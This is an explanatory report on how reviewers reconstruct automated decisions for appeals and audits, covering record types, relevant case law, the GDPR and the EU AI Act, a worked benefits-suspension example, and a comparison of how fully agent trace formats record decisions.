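# Reconstructing automated decisions for review: methods, costs and structured records

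## What it means to reconstruct an automated decision

Reconstructing an automated decision means establishing after the event what a system received, did and returned, under which rule and on whose authority. An automated decision is an outcome that software produces or largely determines, whether or not a person formally approves it. Such decisions can include refusing a benefits claim or a loan, alerting a ward about a patient, and assigning a freight driver to a route. Most are never reviewed, but people appeal some, auditors sample others, and occasionally a run of odd results leads someone to ask what the system has been doing. Reviewers then have to work from whatever evidence remains, often months later.

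The definition of an automated decision is deliberately wide. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) likewise counts both decisions that software produces directly and those that a person bases wholly or partly on its output. The stricter rules in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, apply only to decisions that software makes alone and that have significant effects. A person's signature is often little evidence of how a decision was made. An article in the trade publication TechTarget describes a recruiter who moves a candidate forward after reading a summary and a score that software made from the interview. The recruiter made the decision, but based it on a version of the interview that the software had selected, so a reconstruction has to recover what was on the recruiter's screen.

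### What reconstruction is not

Reconstructing a decision is different from explaining a model in general. A general explanation covers all cases at once, for instance by giving the weight that a credit model attaches to income across every application. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that income may carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decides a particular case. Even a perfect general explanation would therefore not show an applicant how her own application was decided.

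Cobbe and colleagues argue that faults often originate outside the model, in the purpose a system serves, the assumptions behind its design or the way staff use it. A review that examines only the model may therefore miss them. They work from English administrative law, which requires a public decision-maker to consider all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones. A court can check this without knowing how the model computes, by examining the choice of factors, the training data, the data entered for the case and the outputs staff relied on.

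Reconstruction does not settle whether the decision was right. If a reviewer finds that a benefits system used last year's income for a claimant who has since lost her job, that finding stands even if she would have been over the limit anyway. NIST, the US standards agency, also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation (whether it correctly reflects the process) from the accuracy of the decision in its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, calls the rightness of a decision its "merits", a legal term, and argues that a true account of a wrong decision is what allows a reviewer to find the error.

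### Who does it, and how soon

Three groups of people reconstruct decisions, and they are not in the same hurry.

- A *reviewer* judges a past decision, as an appeal officer, auditor, tribunal member or investigator does, and needs the full grounds of one case, usually weeks or months after the event.
- An *operator* works with the system's outputs day to day, as a clinician, dispatcher or credit analyst does, and needs the one or two facts that bear on the next action, often within minutes.
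- A *manager* answers for the system's decisions as a whole, must explain or change them, and needs the pattern across many cases, typically within days of a problem coming to light.

These times are rough and vary widely by sector. No single account suits every reader, and a tribunal member, an engineer and a dispatcher each need a different one. NIST contrasts a tornado warning, where two words are enough because people must act at once, with debugging a system, where the reader may want a long technical account and has time to study it.

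### What "the reasoning" consists of

When people ask for "the reasoning" behind an automated decision, what they can recover depends on how the system works.

A *rule engine* applies written if-then conditions to facts. Its reasoning consists of the rules that fired, the facts that triggered them and the version of the rules in force. For example, a benefits office's engine might refuse a claim because the claimant's savings of 17,000 exceed a limit of 16,000. Decisions of this kind are the easiest to reconstruct. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, holds that a good record of a rule-based system permits a full causal reconstruction. Some engines can produce the account themselves. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes one that applies formal versions of regulations and generates a justification from the result.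 Where the rules reach no satisfactory conclusion, it uses decision trees to work out what further information to request from the user, so anyone reconstructing the decision would also need those requests and the replies.

A *statistical score* combines inputs into a number and compares it with a threshold. In the simplest form, each input has a fixed weight. For example, a hypothetical lender might start at 520 points, add 2 for every thousand of income, subtract 40 for every missed payment, and approve applicants who score 560 or above. It would refuse an applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment because her score would be 520 + 60 − 40 = 540. The reasoning consists of her inputs, the weights and the threshold. The threshold deserves separate attention because a manager usually chose it, rather than a model.

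People often ask which input mattered most to such a score. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it moved the output from a chosen reference point. Against a reference applicant with an income of 40,000 and no missed payments, who scores 600, the lower income accounts for −20 and the missed payment for −40. Against someone with 25,000 and two missed payments, who scores 490, the same two inputs count as +10 and +40, although the decision is the same. A large neural network has no such readable weights, and its attributions are approximations. Solozobov therefore claims less for pure machine learning than for rules, saying that a record can capture the circumstances of the model's output, including the authority for using it, but not the model's internal reasoning.

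An *optimiser* searches a large set of possible plans for the one that scores best on an objective, such as lowest cost, while satisfying a list of constraints. Its reasoning consists of the objective, the constraints and the alternatives it rejected. For example, a haulier's planning software might put a parcel on the afternoon van because the morning route would have taken the driver past the permitted hours. The facts of the individual case explain little, since a parcel may move because of an order on the other side of town, so the reviewer needs the planning problem for the whole day. The reviewer also needs to know whether the customer's preferred plan broke a constraint or only cost more, because an organisation can accept a higher cost more easily than it can change the law on driving hours.

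A *language-model agent* is a program in which a text-generating model chooses actions, calls other software ("tools") and uses the results. For example, a health insurer's agent might look up a coverage policy, query a patient's file and draft a refusal that a nurse then approves. For the purposes of review, the agent's reasoning consists of the prompts, retrieved text, tool calls and generated text. A log can record every step and still omit details a reviewer needs to reconstruct the decision. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but leaves out the query and the data returned. *AuditWeave* (2026) proposes linking each step to the steps it depended on, so that a reader can trace a decision back to the model's output, then to the retrieved passages and the source documents. Such a chain is a form of *provenance*, a description of where data or an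 output came from and what happened to it. Generated text that reads like an account of the agent's reasons is still an output, and it may not match the process that led to the insurer's refusal.

Many working systems combine models, rules and people. For example, a model's score may feed a rule that sends the case to a person, and a reviewer then has to reconstruct every step.

### Event logs and decision records

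An *event log* is a time-ordered list of what software did, usually written for engineers. For the refused loan, it might show that a scoring service returned 540 at 14:03:22 and that the application's status changed to "refused" a second later. An engineer tracing a fault may need nothing more, but the log does not show why the threshold was 560, who had the authority to set it, or whether a credit analyst looked at the file.

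A *decision record* is a single structured entry for one decision that states its inputs, rule, output, authority and limits, and how to challenge it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly treats a decision trace as adequate only if a reader can reconstruct both the decision and its context from it.

*Brain API* (2026), which presents a control system for AI agents, includes a small comparison of a structured record with a conventional log. Its developers wrote six questions an auditor might ask and checked which could be answered from a single entry. All six could be answered from their structured record, but only two on average from the log of a conventional checker, which receives one proposal and admits or rejects it. The developers chose the questions and designed the record, so its full score is unsurprising. The log's low score is more informative. A checker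 that receives only one proposal has no alternatives to record, and extra logging at that point would not supply them. Using the structured record alone, the developers could also re-derive the choice in 10 of 10 decisions by taking the top-ranked option that had passed the policy checks.

That last result shows that the records were consistent, but not that they were true, because a neatly recorded false ranking would lead to the same answer. Brandes separates three easily confused properties. *Conformance* means that a record has the required fields in the required form, which software can check. *Adequacy* means that its answers are specific enough for a reader to use. *Fidelity* means that its account of the decision is true, which requires evidence from outside the record to establish. Among 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts,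 Brandes found one with the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. A check for blank fields accepts that entry, but a reader cannot use it. In another, the platform admitted that it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the form would upload.

According to Brandes, an event needs only an ordinary log, not a record, when inspection or the mechanical application of an agreed rule decides the matter. This test is sensible but harder to apply than it looks, because a claimant may later dispute a fact that the software treated as obvious.

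### How a decision came about and why it was justified

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0) distinguishes "what happened" in a system, "how" it reached a decision, and "why", which includes what the output means to its user. For review, the important distinction is between how and why. An *explanation* describes how the system reached the decision, while a *justification* gives the reasons that make the decision acceptable and, as Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes, need not describe the actual process.

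Górski compares technical explanations and justifications with what people expect of a judge. They ask her for the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not for the pattern of neurons that fired while she considered the case. One of his examples of a technical explanation is that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. This may be accurate, but it doesn't establish whether the lender was entitled to count age against anyone, which is what the applicant would want to contest. Górski concludes that consumers should receive justifications, and he is persuasive about the needs of a person contesting a refusal.

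A good justification is easy to write after a decision has been made, and Górski expects that language models could produce convincing ones. An *after-the-fact justification* is a reason supplied later that was not the actual ground for the decision, and courts in several countries treat such reasons with suspicion. A reconstruction therefore needs both a justification and an account of what the software did, and the rule in the justification must be the rule that the software applied. A *reason code*, which is a standard short label for a ground of decision, chosen from a fixed list, must also match what the software did. For example, "Insufficient income" is a fair label for a refusal only if income counted against the applicant.

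### Why the work is hard

Poor record-keeping causes some of the difficulty, but much of it would remain in a well-run organisation. A customer database normally holds only current values, so once somebody corrects an address or an income figure, the value used in an earlier decision may be gone. Models change too. When a bank retrains its credit model or moves the threshold, the old version and the software it needed may be lost or no longer run.

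The evidence that does survive is spread across several places, which Solozobov calls the fragmented trace problem. Machine-learning software logs the model's outputs, rule engines log which rules they evaluated, monitoring tools log system health and data movement, and governance documents specify what to keep but not in what format. These layers need not share a common reference to the decision. Solozobov reports that none of more than 25 existing formats covers all four layers, though he is proposing his own format and set the criteria for the comparison. Someone else may also own part of the evidence. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and its intellectual property was protected.

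When staff leave, the organisation loses whatever they knew but never wrote down. Staff often fail to record organisational matters because it does not occur to them that anyone will need the information, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". Manuals are a poor substitute because daily practice tends to drift away from them. Incomplete records may also lead a reviewer to examine the wrong part of the process. However, keeping everything raises privacy risks and leaves the reviewer with too much material to work through.

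### The order of the work

Reconstruction begins with deciding what the review must answer, since a dispute about a claimant's income and a complaint about a biased model require different evidence. The reviewer, or an engineer on the reviewer's behalf, then collects the traces of the decision and lists the gaps. If enough has survived, the next step is *replay*, which means running the recorded decision process again under the recorded conditions to see whether it produces the same output. Anyone stating the reasons for the decision can have some confidence that they were the real ones only after this work. Both its annual cost to an organisation and the case for writing a record when each decision is made depend heavily on the organisation's *review rate*, the share of decisions that somebody later reviews.

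## Settling what the review must answer

People seldom phrase a complaint as a question that evidence can answer. A claimant who writes that the computer got her case wrong may mean that it used a false figure, that nobody gave her a reason, that the system treats everyone in her position badly, or that somebody should be held responsible. Each complaint needs different evidence, and a reviewer who requests data before choosing between them is likely to ask for far too much.

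### Four questions a review may ask

The simplest question is whether the outcome was correct. For a rule-based decision, the reviewer needs the true facts on the relevant date and the rule then in force, and can apply the rule to those facts again. In the earlier example of a claim refused over a savings limit of 16,000, a bank statement for that date may be enough, and the reviewer then doesn't need to read the rule engine's source code. Decisions based on forecasts are harder to check. Nobody can know whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, because she never received the loan, so the reviewer can only check whether her data were right and whether the lender followed its own policy.

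A review may instead have to determine whether the decision was lawful and reasoned when the organisation took it. The relevant evidence then dates from the time of the decision and includes the notice the organisation sent, the inputs the system held, the version of the rule it applied, the authority behind that rule and any sign that a person considered the case. A correct refusal can still be unlawful if the organisation gave no reasons for it, so it does not help to rescore the applicant with a better model or to have staff state that the refusal would have been right anyway.

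Determining whether the system is faulty requires looking at many cases. One file can expose a fault, such as an engine that reads last year's income, but it cannot show how many people the fault affected. Suppose a reviewer draws 200 refusals at random from 10,000 and finds that the engine used last year's income in 3 of them. The best estimate is 150 affected people, with a 95% interval from roughly 50 to 430. A larger sample would narrow that range, but another week on the original complainant's file would not. Dates of software changes also help, because a fault often begins with a change.

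The last question is who is responsible. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, separates understanding the reasons for a government decision from identifying the official or institution that is accountable for it. An organisation can do either without the other. The useful evidence here is almost entirely about people and contracts rather than the model's arithmetic. It shows who chose the system's purpose, set the threshold, approved the version, supplied the data and had the power to override the result.

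### Reasons given at the time

Courts that review public decisions mostly ask the second question. In the United States, they judge a federal agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The US Supreme Court gave the modern statement of this rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a case about a policy rather than an automated decision. In September 2017 the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had entered the country as children. Her only ground was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after a court had found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, added that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that several policy considerations counted against it. The Court refused to consider either of these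 new grounds.

An agency whose reasons are inadequate has two options under this rule. It can explain its original reasons more fully, without adding new ones, or it can take a new decision, which may rest on new reasons but must go through the required procedure. The government objected that a new decision would be an empty formality. The Court answered that the rule keeps agencies accountable, gives people confidence that the stated reasons are not just convenient in litigation, and spares everyone from having to respond to changing reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented on this point, thought the rule limited what lawyers may argue, not what officials may add. The majority objected to the timing of late reasons, whoever offered them.

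Everyone in the case agreed that the department was entitled to end the programme. The department lost because Duke's memorandum did not show that she had considered keeping the protection from deportation while withdrawing the associated benefits, or how far people had come to rely on the programme. There may have been a good reason to reject the first option, but that did not show she had considered it. The equivalent gap in an automated decision is a factor that the law requires the decision-maker to weigh but the system never received. A reviewer can find such a gap by checking the list of inputs, without examining the model.

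The rule binds federal agencies in court but does not bind private lenders. If an agency refused a claim because the claimant had too much in savings, the rule would stop it from defending the refusal in court on the ground that the claimant had also missed a deadline. An internal appeal that decides the claim afresh may be free to consider the deadline, so the reviewer has to know which kind of review this is before choosing the question.

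EU institutions have a general duty to state reasons under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to Brandes, the case law requires the statement to disclose the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally, and treats an inadequate statement as a procedural defect even if the decision was right in substance. Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901, which he also cites, is more specific. Where an Australian Act requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on material questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. A reviewer in any country can use these requirements as a checklist.

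### Explaining an automated decision under the GDPR

Data-protection law applies to private companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for decisions of this kind, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

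The word "solely" covers more decisions than it seems to. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this happens if another company draws strongly on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, C-203/22, 27 February 2025) gives the fullest account of what a person can demand. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent, including a score, suggested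 that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company supplied nothing further and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

The Court held that CK could require an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain, and must let her understand which of her personal data were used in the decision. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

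Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would meet this requirement. The right exists so that a person can contest a decision, and for that she needs a short account she can understand and use. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The hypothetical loan applicant above, who scored 540 against a threshold of 560, could learn that she would have passed with an income of 40,000 instead of 30,000, or with no missed payment. She could then dispute the missed payment if she had in fact paid.

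That limits what counts as an explanation, but not what a reviewer may examine. An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify the information. Most of this would be a poor explanation for a customer, but it would help a reviewer check whether the explanation she received was true. The Vienna court saw clear signs that CK's was not, since the assessment the operator relied on had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If so, the Court of Justice held, the company must also explain the difference between the result it gave CK and the one the operator relied on.

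Companies often answer such requests by claiming a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the material to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision did. A claim of secrecy is therefore not a reason to leave evidence out of the review, though it may affect who reads it.

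### The AI Act's logs and right to explanation

The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep evidence for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public services. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires *providers*, who develop a system or put their name to it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for *deployers*, who use it. Unless another law requires longer, an office that refuses a claim in January could lawfully delete the logs before the claimant appeals in September. Article 12 is mainly about detecting risks and monitoring how a system operates, so a compliant log may leave out who set a threshold and why.

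None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out the amended timetable as follows.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Automatic logs, kept by providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
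| Articles 12, 19 and 26, for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | An explanation to the person affected by a decision based on an Annex III system | 2 August 2026, on the wording of Article 113 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. A lender that installed a scoring system in 2025 and did not change its design might never have to keep these logs.

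Article 86 gives a person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects, or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions in which a human played a real part, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The date it takes effect is less certain than the table suggests. Article 86 was not postponed, but the definition of a high-risk system that it depends on, in Article 6, was. It is therefore debatable whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027, and until then a reviewer would do better to base a request on the GDPR where it applies.

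### The UK's rules

The UK departed from the EU text when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles allow significant automated decisions more widely but keep tight restrictions on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply when there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

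A UK review may therefore depend on what the person who signed the decision did. The time spent on the file, the information on the screen and the record of how often that officer departs from the system's recommendation are better evidence of this than the signature. Brandes reports the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's suggestion that English law may have to give officials a way to prove that they reached their own view instead of accepting the software's output. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but particular statutes and the requirements of fairness often create one, so the reviewer must find out which duty applies before testing a decision against it.

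### Whether opaque models need a new kind of record

Lawyers disagree about whether duties written for human decision-makers can work when the reasoning happens inside a model that nobody can read. Some argue that they can, because the duties concern matters outside the model. Cobbe and colleagues argued this for English administrative law, and the Court of Justice took a similar view when it held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article about EU bodies that use AI to inform their decisions, expresses more doubt, describing the duty to give reasons as a useful starting point that leaves several things unclear. It finds that neither data-protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps.

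Proposals for new records differ in what they would document. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for US agencies, which would document the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system used in an administrative action. Under this proposal, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Brandes wants a record of each individual decision, made when the decision is issued, because a reader cannot tell an accurate later account from a rationalisation. The dossier would help most with deciding whether a system is faulty and who is responsible for it, but a reviewer needs the individual record to see which savings figure the system used for one claimant.

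Caputo himself provides the best argument against adding more paperwork. He says that layers of procedure have made US government harder to understand, and mentions a recent revision of an air-quality standard that took three years and a 200-page preamble to change one number. He answers that agencies could reuse one evaluation across many decisions. That is plausible for a stable system, but less so for one whose supplier updates it every few weeks.

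The existing duties seem to set out adequately what an organisation has to show. They do much less to ensure that the evidence survives, which is the better argument for a new record. But if the law requires someone to weigh a claimant's circumstances and an opaque model did all the weighing, there may be no readable reasons for any record to preserve. In that case, a person has to take the decision properly, or the office has to use a system whose reasons people can read.

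### Writing the question down

Zhao and colleagues, whose work Brandes draws on, argue that before checking a claim such as "a person approves every external email", one must specify the policy, the scope, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The evidence can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. The same approach suits a review, and for a single complaint these specifications should fit on a page.

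1. Identify the decision by its reference, date and outcome, and name every organisation that contributed to it, including any supplier of a score.
2. Choose one of the four questions and write it so that the answer is yes or no. If the complaint raises two, write both and say which comes first.
3. Name the rule or legal standard, the version in force on the date of the decision, and whether evidence that emerged later counts.
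4. List the few records that would settle the question and who wrote each one. Look for at least one from outside the organisation, because records written only by the party under review cannot prove that nothing is missing.
5. Write down which findings would mean yes, which would mean no, and which would leave the matter undecided.
6. State what the review will leave out, and who may widen it.
7. Send the data request, limited to the records in step 4, and ask the organisation to suspend deletion of anything related.

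For the claimant refused over her savings, the question might be whether they exceeded 16,000 on the date of her claim. The reviewer needs the rule in force on that date and statements covering it for all her accounts. If the total is above 16,000, the answer is yes; otherwise it is no, though a missing statement may leave the question undecided. If she complains instead that the refusal letter gave no reason, the question becomes whether the letter met the duty that applied when the office sent it. The reviewer then needs the letter and the text of that duty, not her bank statements.

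## Collecting the traces and finding the gaps

After writing down the question, the reviewer has to find out what evidence still exists. The order of work matters because some traces disappear while the reviewer is looking for others. An invented case illustrates this.

A benefits office pays a claimant housing support every month. Before each payment, a supplier's model gives the claim a fraud-risk score between 0 and 1, and the office's software proposes a suspension if the score exceeds a threshold. On 3 March the claim scored 0.82 against a threshold of 0.80, an officer confirmed the suspension, and the office stopped the payment. The claimant appeals on 9 June, arguing that the office had her old address. By then staff have corrected the address, the supplier has replaced the model, and the office has raised the threshold to 0.85. The reviewer has to establish whether the office followed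 its own rule on 3 March and whether it used the right address.

### Fixing the boundary and stopping deletion

The reviewer first settles where the decision begins and ends. This one ends with the letter that told the claimant about the suspension. The review has to start before the score, because the appeal is about her address. It has to cover the office's handling of her change of address in February and the choice of threshold. It can leave out her original award of housing support, which nobody disputes.

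The Decision Event Schema, Solozobov's proposed format for recording single decisions, has fields that link a decision to the earlier ones that fed into it and label each as an input, a constraint, an override or context. He found no earlier source that treated these links as a separate requirement. Most reviewers will have no such record, so they must ask staff how the process works and then check the answer against what the systems did.

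The next step is to stop routine deletion, preferably on the same day. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, advise investigators to collect the evidence that disappears fastest first. Their list starts with the memory of the processors that run the model, the text assembled for the model, network traffic and the host computer's memory, then continues through logs, document stores and an agent's saved memory to the model's weights and training data. This order suits someone who arrives during an incident. Three months later, everything listed before the logs has gone unless somebody saved it, so the reviewer of an appeal does better to sort the surviving records by their next deletion date. The invented office keeps monthly backups for a year but keeps session logs, which record what each screen displayed, for only 90 days. The session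 logs for 3 March were deleted on 1 June, eight days before the appeal arrived.

The instruction to stop deleting records must also reach suppliers. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan reported in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation requires. That works for incidents noticed quickly, but many appeals arrive later than 30 days. Some customers also have agreements under which the supplier stores nothing.

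Settings files and document stores keep changing during the review, so the reviewer takes dated copies. The reviewer also computes a *hash* of each copy, a short fingerprint of its contents, to be able to show later that nobody has altered it.

### Finding the systems and joining their records

The reviewer then lists every system that may hold a trace, who owns it, and when its data will be deleted. The office has a payment system, a customer database, a settings file containing the threshold, the case system officers work in, and an archive of letters. The supplier has the scoring service. Backups, meeting minutes, software change requests and the claimant's own papers are easy to forget. The claimant's papers are valuable because the office does not control them.

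Piernot and Ana Jankov note in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log what goes into and out of an AI service but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing. Two of those last four items changed between March and June in the invented case. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues also want separate records of each component's inputs and outputs, a change log for each version, and the state of any tool the agent used, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent acted.

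Putting the events in time order requires some care with clocks. The supplier's log gives the time of the score as 08:14 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while the office's systems use local time, an hour ahead. Without the correction, the score seems to have waited an hour before anything happened. The reviewer also has to separate the date of an event from the date on which somebody entered it:

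- 20 January: the claimant moves.
- 10 February: she reports the move by letter.
- 3 March, 09:14: the model returns 0.82 and the software proposes a suspension.
- 3 March, 09:31: an officer opens the case and confirms.
- 2 April: staff enter the new address.
- 14 April: the supplier replaces version 4 of the model with version 5.
- 1 May: the office raises the threshold to 0.85.

Sorting by time does not prove that two records concern the same decision. The office identifies the payment by a payment number, which the supplier never receives, and the supplier uses its own request number. The office's log of outgoing requests contains both numbers, so the reviewer can link the records. If it didn't, the reviewer could have looked for a score of 0.82 at 08:14, but the supplier scored 300 claims in that minute and four of them received 0.82. Anyone who matches records by time and score should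 say that the match is an inference.

### What the officer saw and changed

The officer's confirmation is part of the decision, so the reviewer needs to know what she saw, how long she spent on the case and what she changed. The case system records that she opened the case at 09:31:10, confirmed the suspension at 09:31:52 and edited nothing. A clear case may need only 42 seconds, so the time alone does not prove carelessness, but comparing it with her other cases gives the reviewer better evidence. If she confirmed 212 of the 214 suspensions proposed to her that month, all at about the same speed, the software was probably making the decisions and she was only approving them.

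It is harder to establish what was on her screen, because the session log is gone. The office can install the March version of the screen on a test system and load the data from a backup. This shows what the screen would have displayed, but not whether she scrolled down to the claimant's letter. The reviewer should ask her about it before showing her any documents. After three months and several hundred cases she may remember little, and she could easily infer a plausible reason from them and mistake it for a memory.

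An organisation chart cannot replace this evidence. In its advice on the EU's AI Act, the privacy association IAPP asks for a named reviewer, her authority to decide, the events that should make her intervene, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Solozobov's schema has fields for the reviewer who overrode the system, the original output, what she chose instead, her reason and the time she took. It requires most of these fields only when the reviewer disagrees with the system. If she accepts an automated proposal, the compulsory entry is that no override occurred, so the record can be the same whether she studied the proposal carefully for an hour or accepted it with a single click.

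### Marking each fact

The reviewer can now fill in a table of the facts that the question requires. For the suspended payment it might look like this:

| Required fact | Evidence available in June | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Address used | Backups of 1 March and 1 April both contain the old address | Found |
| Other inputs | The request log keeps 11 of 14 fields and masks the rest | Partly found |
| Score | 0.82 in the payment system and in the supplier's log | Found |
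| Threshold on 3 March | 0.80, from the history of the settings file | Found |
| Reason for choosing 0.80 | No minute or note | Never recorded |
| Model version | Version 4, but only on the supplier's word | Partly found |
| Effect of the address on the score | The supplier claims a trade secret | Withheld |
| What the officer saw | The screen design and backup data, but no session log | Partly found |
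| Time the officer spent | 42 seconds, from the case system | Found |
| Officer's reason for confirming | No note | Never recorded |

The reviewer uses the marks to decide what to do next. A partly found fact justifies looking for a second source, and a withheld one calls for a formal demand. Before concluding that nobody recorded a fact, the reviewer should check that logging was switched on and that the right person looked. After that, further searching is a waste of time, but the absence may itself be a finding. If the law required the officer to give a reason, the empty entry largely settles the question. If somebody did record the fact but every copy has since been deleted, the table should give the date of deletion instead of "never recorded".

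Some entries rest on more than one trace. Neither backup dates from 3 March, but the old address appears in both, so it was almost certainly in use between them. A hash in the log could confirm this. Solozobov recommends storing personal inputs as hashes to protect privacy. A reviewer cannot read the address from such a log but can hash the address in the backup and compare the two hashes. They will match only if the address had exactly the same format in both places.

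### How today's data give the wrong answer

A reviewer who skipped this work and opened the live systems would find a score of 0.82 and a threshold of 0.85, and conclude that the office had broken its own rule. Rerunning the claim through the current model might give 0.46, which would seem to confirm an error in March. The address on file would be correct, so the claimant's complaint about it would look mistaken. The reviewer would then uphold her appeal for the wrong reason and reject her complaint about the address, which was the only thing she had right.

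The evidence from March supports a different account. The score exceeded the threshold then in force, so the office followed its rule. But the office used an address the claimant had corrected by letter three weeks earlier.

The new score of 0.46 doesn't show whether the right address alone would have brought the original score down to 0.80 or below, because the model changed as well as the address. To find out, the reviewer would need a replay on version 4 or evidence from the supplier about how much the address affected the score.

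### The Decision Event Schema and the agent pilot

The table above covers one case. A general list of facts would let reviewers compare systems and see in advance which questions they could answer about each one. The Decision Event Schema is an attempt at such a list, with six groups of fields: the context, including each input and its version; the logic applied; links to other systems; indicators of quality, such as confidence and the age of the data; human overrides; and timing. Only ten fields are compulsory in every record. They include the output and the time, but not the inputs or the model version. Solozobov offers three levels of detail because full records cost more to keep. At the lightest level, a valid record of the suspension could omit the address, the score and the threshold, which would make it almost useless for this appeal.

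A pilot study from May 2026 tried a related list on AI agents. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, asked how much of an agent's decision a reader could recover from the traces that six vendors' formats produce. He used seven classes of fact:

- the inputs;
- the policy applied;
- the identity of the operator;
- the limits of what the agent had permission to do;
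- the model's reasoning;
- the action taken;
- the state of affairs afterwards.

His software works in six stages. It collects fragments such as messages and tool calls, puts them in time order, and links each action to the prompt or plan that led to it. It then finds where one decision ends and the next begins, assigns the fragments to the seven classes, and reports how completely it could fill each class. A person handling an appeal sets the decision's boundaries first, because the appeal already names the decision, but the software does this fourth because it has to discover the decisions in a stream of events.

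Each class is rated fully fillable, partially fillable, structurally unfillable (the trace has no fragment of the right type) or opaque (the evidence may exist, but outsiders cannot inspect it). Fully fillable classes score 1, partially fillable ones 0.5 and the others 0, so a format that fully fills six of the seven classes and scores 0 on the seventh reaches 85.7%.

| Format | Not fully recovered, apart from the reasoning | Completeness |
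|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Nothing | 85.7% |
| OpenAI Agents | Nothing | 85.7% |
| LangSmith | State afterwards | 71.4% |
| Anthropic Claude tool use | Policy | 71.4% |
| OpenTelemetry, as used by Google's Vertex Agent Engine | Policy, permission, state afterwards | 42.9% |
| Model Context Protocol | Policy, operator identity; inputs and state afterwards in part | 42.9% |

The action could be recovered from all six formats, but the model's reasoning could not be recovered from any of them. Formats with the same total score can still differ in ways that matter to a review. OpenTelemetry and the Model Context Protocol have the same score, but the OpenTelemetry example identifies the operator without showing what the agent had permission to do, while the Model Context Protocol example shows the agent's permissions without identifying the operator.

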